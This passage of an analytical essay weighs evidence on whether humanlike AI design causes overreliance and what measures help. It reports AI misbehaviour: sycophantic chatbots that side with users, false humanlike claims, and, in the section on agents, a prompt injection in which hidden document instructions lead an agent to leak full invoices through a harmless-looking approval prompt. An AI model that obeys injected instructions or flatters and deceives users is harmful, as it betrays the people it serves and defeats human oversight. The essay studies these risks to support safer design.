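A better reply is that the tasks, such as guessing strangers' incomes, were too short and impersonal for people to grow attached to the advisor. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to a long-term test. Its warm versions raised self-reported reliance only slightly, and it did not track whether the advice was right. The strongest remaining argument for premise 2 therefore concerns personal advice from an AI that someone has used for months, where the evidence is weakest.

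Humanlike features might also work by making an AI seem competent. Hearing a voice made people rate the same text as more accurate, and an authoritative tone strongly influenced what listeners chose. In such cases the design increases reliance, but not for the reason given in premise 2. Users may follow the advice because the AI sounds knowledgeable, without finding it any more human. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, competence raised trust but not perceived human-likeness. Reliance of this kind would support a rule against sounding more certain than the system's accuracy warrants, and that rule should also apply to a robotic voice or a page of statistics.

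A plainer assistant might even have more influence, if people think machines are objective. In the flood experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the plainest assistant weakened people's confidence in the experts the most, but it did not change their decisions detectably more than the others did. A plain style also doesn't always suggest expertise. A participant quoted in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found one answer machinelike because it was too formal, and thought an expert or a professor would have answered more colloquially. The evidence that plainness increases reliance is about as limited as the evidence that humanlike design does.

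### Premise 3: the added reliance is misplaced

An AI's face is not evidence that its answer is correct, so any reliance the face adds is unjustified, but that reliance can still improve decisions. Suppose that exactly one of the user and the AI is right in each disagreement, and that a face makes users switch to the AI's answer in 5 more of every 100 disagreements, regardless of whether that answer is right. If the AI is right in 80% of these disagreements, 4 of the extra switches correct a mistake and 1 introduces one, so users gain 3 right answers. If the AI is right in only 40%, 2 switches correct a mistake and 3 introduce one, so users end up with 1 fewer right answer.

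People also tend to give too little weight to good advice, so a feature that makes them listen more could be useful. Whether it is useful depends on how harmful the mistakes are, as well as how many there are. In the 80% case, the face is harmful overall only if a wrong switch does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a recipe.

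Premise 3 is more convincing where a humanlike feature makes wrong answers in particular more credible or more common. In the smart-speaker experiments, speech made false answers more credible but had little effect on accurate ones. Training models to be warm made them less accurate, especially with users who were sad or mistaken. However, companies could address both problems without making an AI less humanlike, by showing a transcript of spoken answers and by training warm models for accuracy too.

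### Premise 4: restriction would help at an acceptable cost

Restricting humanlike design can only remove the reliance that such design adds, and people also rely too much on systems with no persona. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring, some of them with only a label from an AI to help. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

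It is also unclear how much restriction would achieve. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) surveys ways to make AI-written text less humanlike. For each paper, it records separately if anyone tested whether the change made the system seem less human and if anyone tested whether it reduced effects such as reliance or trust. Legislators need the second kind of test, because a change could make a system seem less human without affecting people's decisions.

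The downside of restricting humanlike design depends on the product. Some Chinese users lost virtual partners they had talked to for years, but users of an AI writing tool might hardly notice a restriction. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), participants who had written with an AI agent generally saw it as a tool and thought that tools did not need to seem humanlike. Some found the idea of a more humanlike agent unsettling. The software company SAP already has an ethics policy, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), that forbids AI systems that encourage users' affection or empathy. Restricting humanlike design in business software would therefore probably have little downside.

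Warning labels are less burdensome than restrictions, but they may not work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version also mentioned harm to relationships. These warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

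The experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The strongest warning lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. But a company that measured only trust would have concluded that its warning worked.

### Reasons that do not depend on reliance

Overreliance alone is therefore a weak reason to restrict humanlike design in general. Other reasons to restrict it would hold even if it never changed anyone's decision.

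One reason to restrict humanlike design is that it can deceive people. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) lists users' belief that they are talking to a human as an immediate harm. Deceiving people is wrong even if they lose nothing by it. A clear notice mostly prevents this kind of deception, but it may not prevent subtler false beliefs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using the relationship-seeking versions for a month raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. Whether any AI is conscious is disputed, but a chatbot's claim to have had a childhood is plainly false. A rule could forbid such claims without forbidding a pleasant voice.

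Attachment is a separate concern, although researchers sometimes call it overreliance too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) applies the word to emotional use of an AI that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Someone can rely on a companion too much in this sense even if it never gives a wrong answer, so experiments on switch rates can't resolve this concern.

The evidence against humanlike design is stronger here. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one more case per 23 people than relationship-avoiding versions, and one more per 11 among people who also discussed personal topics. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. However,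 "wanting" meant feeling sad when conversations ended, which is much milder than addiction.

A friendly AI may also lead people to reveal secrets. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how users disclose more when they feel the AI won't judge them, which strengthens the relationship. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions raised people's comfort with sharing personal information by only 2.5 points, on a scale where the average was already 68. Assigning people to discuss personal topics raised it by 6.7 points. Since people confide in cold chatbots nearly as readily, limits on what companies may store and sell would protect them better than limits on design.

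The case for protecting children is partly precautionary. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) lists children, people in crisis and people with limited digital literacy among those at disproportionate risk. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes harms that have little to do with bad advice, such as a chatbot displacing human relationships or failing to interrupt self-harm. Few experiments have tested how humanlike design affects children, but society already restricts many things for minors on limited evidence, and restrictions limited to minors leave adults free to choose. This is a reasonable basis for banning virtual girlfriends for 13-year-olds, but a much weaker one for removing the voice from an AI maths tutor.

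### Measures aimed at perceived competence

If people follow AI mainly because they think it is competent, it makes sense to show them when it isn't. The difficulty is doing so without making them ignore good advice as well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three measures on 400 people, who answered hard logic questions from a law school admission test before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the answer. Another saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted. A third got reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers cases in which the participant and the model disagreed:

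| Measure | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people in these groups also followed right advice less often, though this drop was not statistically significant. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If the advice is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the rates in the table imply that highlighting prevents about 4 switches to wrong answers but also prevents about 11 switches to right ones. Highlighting would improve accuracy only if the advice were wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements.

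The disclaimer seems to avoid this problem. It was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, but it did not do so when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the measures significantly improved overall accuracy on either task. Disclaimers may also lose their effect outside a ten-minute experiment. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI companies repeat them whatever the topic or risk, and that users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty.

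Researchers in other trials have also had trouble helping people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 28% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones. Richer interfaces changed how often they followed the advice, but not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis's review likewise found that several measures at best had no effect on appropriate reliance.

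Hesitant wording made people check medical answers more, so expressing uncertainty can help users who have another source to consult. Showing the model's confidence is riskier when the model is overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which seeing a model's answers made participants more confident in their own, especially when they also saw how confident the model was. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a banner saying that confidence in a particular response is low. This is more informative than a standing disclaimer if the banner appears on the responses that are actually unreliable.

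Prompt feedback on accuracy has the best evidence behind it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students followed a bad assistant much less often once they had learned that its earlier answers were wrong. But someone who asks about a rash or a career change may wait months for the correct answer, or never learn it. An assistant's good record also makes people more likely to accept its next error. Companies could give users accuracy figures for each kind of question, since a model excellent at arithmetic may be poor at tax law.

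Links to sources let users check an answer, but many won't. *VArify* (2026) notes that citations can leave users with a lot of material to review, and cites research in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams. A short quotation of the supporting passage would be quicker to check than a list of links.

Users could also see answers from several models. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people were more accurate with three AI advisors than with one, but that five brought no further gain. One dissenting advisor reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, because people find agreement persuasive.

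**Added steps.** A designer can also make users do some work before they get an answer. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately inconvenient ones. These chatbots:

- required prompts of at least 20 words, and replied at about half the length of the prompt
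- asked users to draft their own answer first
- blurred the reply unless users held down four keys
- hid the reply again after 15 seconds
- gave only one sentence at a time
- replied only with questions

All six increased workload, time and participants' feeling that the writing was their own. The first raised the average time from about 3.2 minutes to 6.6, and all six took longer on average than writing without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' later recall of their text averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the one that only asked questions and 0.88 when they had written alone. Drafting an answer first did not improve recall. Some people got around the obstacles. One padded prompts with rows of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text.

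This study can't show whether friction reduces overreliance, because the paragraphs had no right answer and the researchers did not measure whether anyone accepted bad advice. A stronger feeling of ownership might make people defend a mistake they took from the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, but participants often found the most effective measures frustrating. Friction therefore suits rare and serious decisions better than everyday questions.

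Making users more aware of the risks may not be enough. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as overconfidence, flattery and humanlike claims. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour. In the flood experiment, participants who thought they knew more about AI relied on the assistant more.

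### Agents that act after approval

Overreliance can do more damage when an AI agent acts on the user's behalf, because the agent carries out the bad recommendations the user approves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

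Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Full log of the agent's steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with a summary of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People who saw more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took twice as long and had a heavier workload. The summary's estimated improvement of 8 percentage points over the log could be due to chance. People who saw only the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though none of these prompts had a humanlike persona.

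People may stop reading these prompts if they see too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider this "approval fatigue" a core weakness of human oversight. Timing also matters. In a 48-person experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), asking for confirmation at intermediate points cut the time people needed by 13.5%, and 81% preferred it. A few well-timed, informative prompts are probably safer than constant ones.

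### A medical text assistant with no persona

Restricting humanlike design would not change a hospital system that displays a suggested diagnosis as plain text, with no name, voice or small talk, but doctors might still rely on it far too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly made by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

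Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none.

But hospitals should not simply discourage reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the level achieved without AI. According to the paper, people also defer more when an answer is harder to check. The most promising measures would therefore make checking easier. The system could show which features of the scan led to its suggestion and how often it had been wrong on similar cases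 at the same hospital. Doctors could also record their own reading first, at least for serious diagnoses, although this takes time and might make some too stubborn.

### A voiced companion that gives financial tips

The argument for restriction is much stronger when a companion app has talked to a lonely man in a warm voice every evening for six months and then begins to recommend shares. Their personal conversations have made the app seem like a friend, and he may follow its advice partly for that reason. He hears the tips instead of reading them, so he may miss an error. If he knows little about investing, he can't easily judge the advice. The company may also earn money when he takes it.

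Premise 2 remains uncertain even in this case, because no experiment described here has followed companion users making real investments. But the other reasons for restriction apply too. He is attached to the app, which makes its advice harder to refuse, and he has probably told it about his savings and debts.

Giving a companion app a plainer voice would not solve overreliance for a user who remembers six months of friendship with it. It would be better to restrict the app from acting as both companion and financial adviser. The law could bar companion apps from recommending particular investments. The user would lose little, because he could keep the companion and get financial advice elsewhere. A milder rule could allow recommendations but require them in writing, with their sources, the app's past results and any commission the company earns.

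If the app could also buy the shares, it should not do so just because he said "yes" aloud in the middle of a friendly conversation. It should first show him the amount, the risk and any limit he had set earlier, such as never investing the rent money, and then wait a day before buying.
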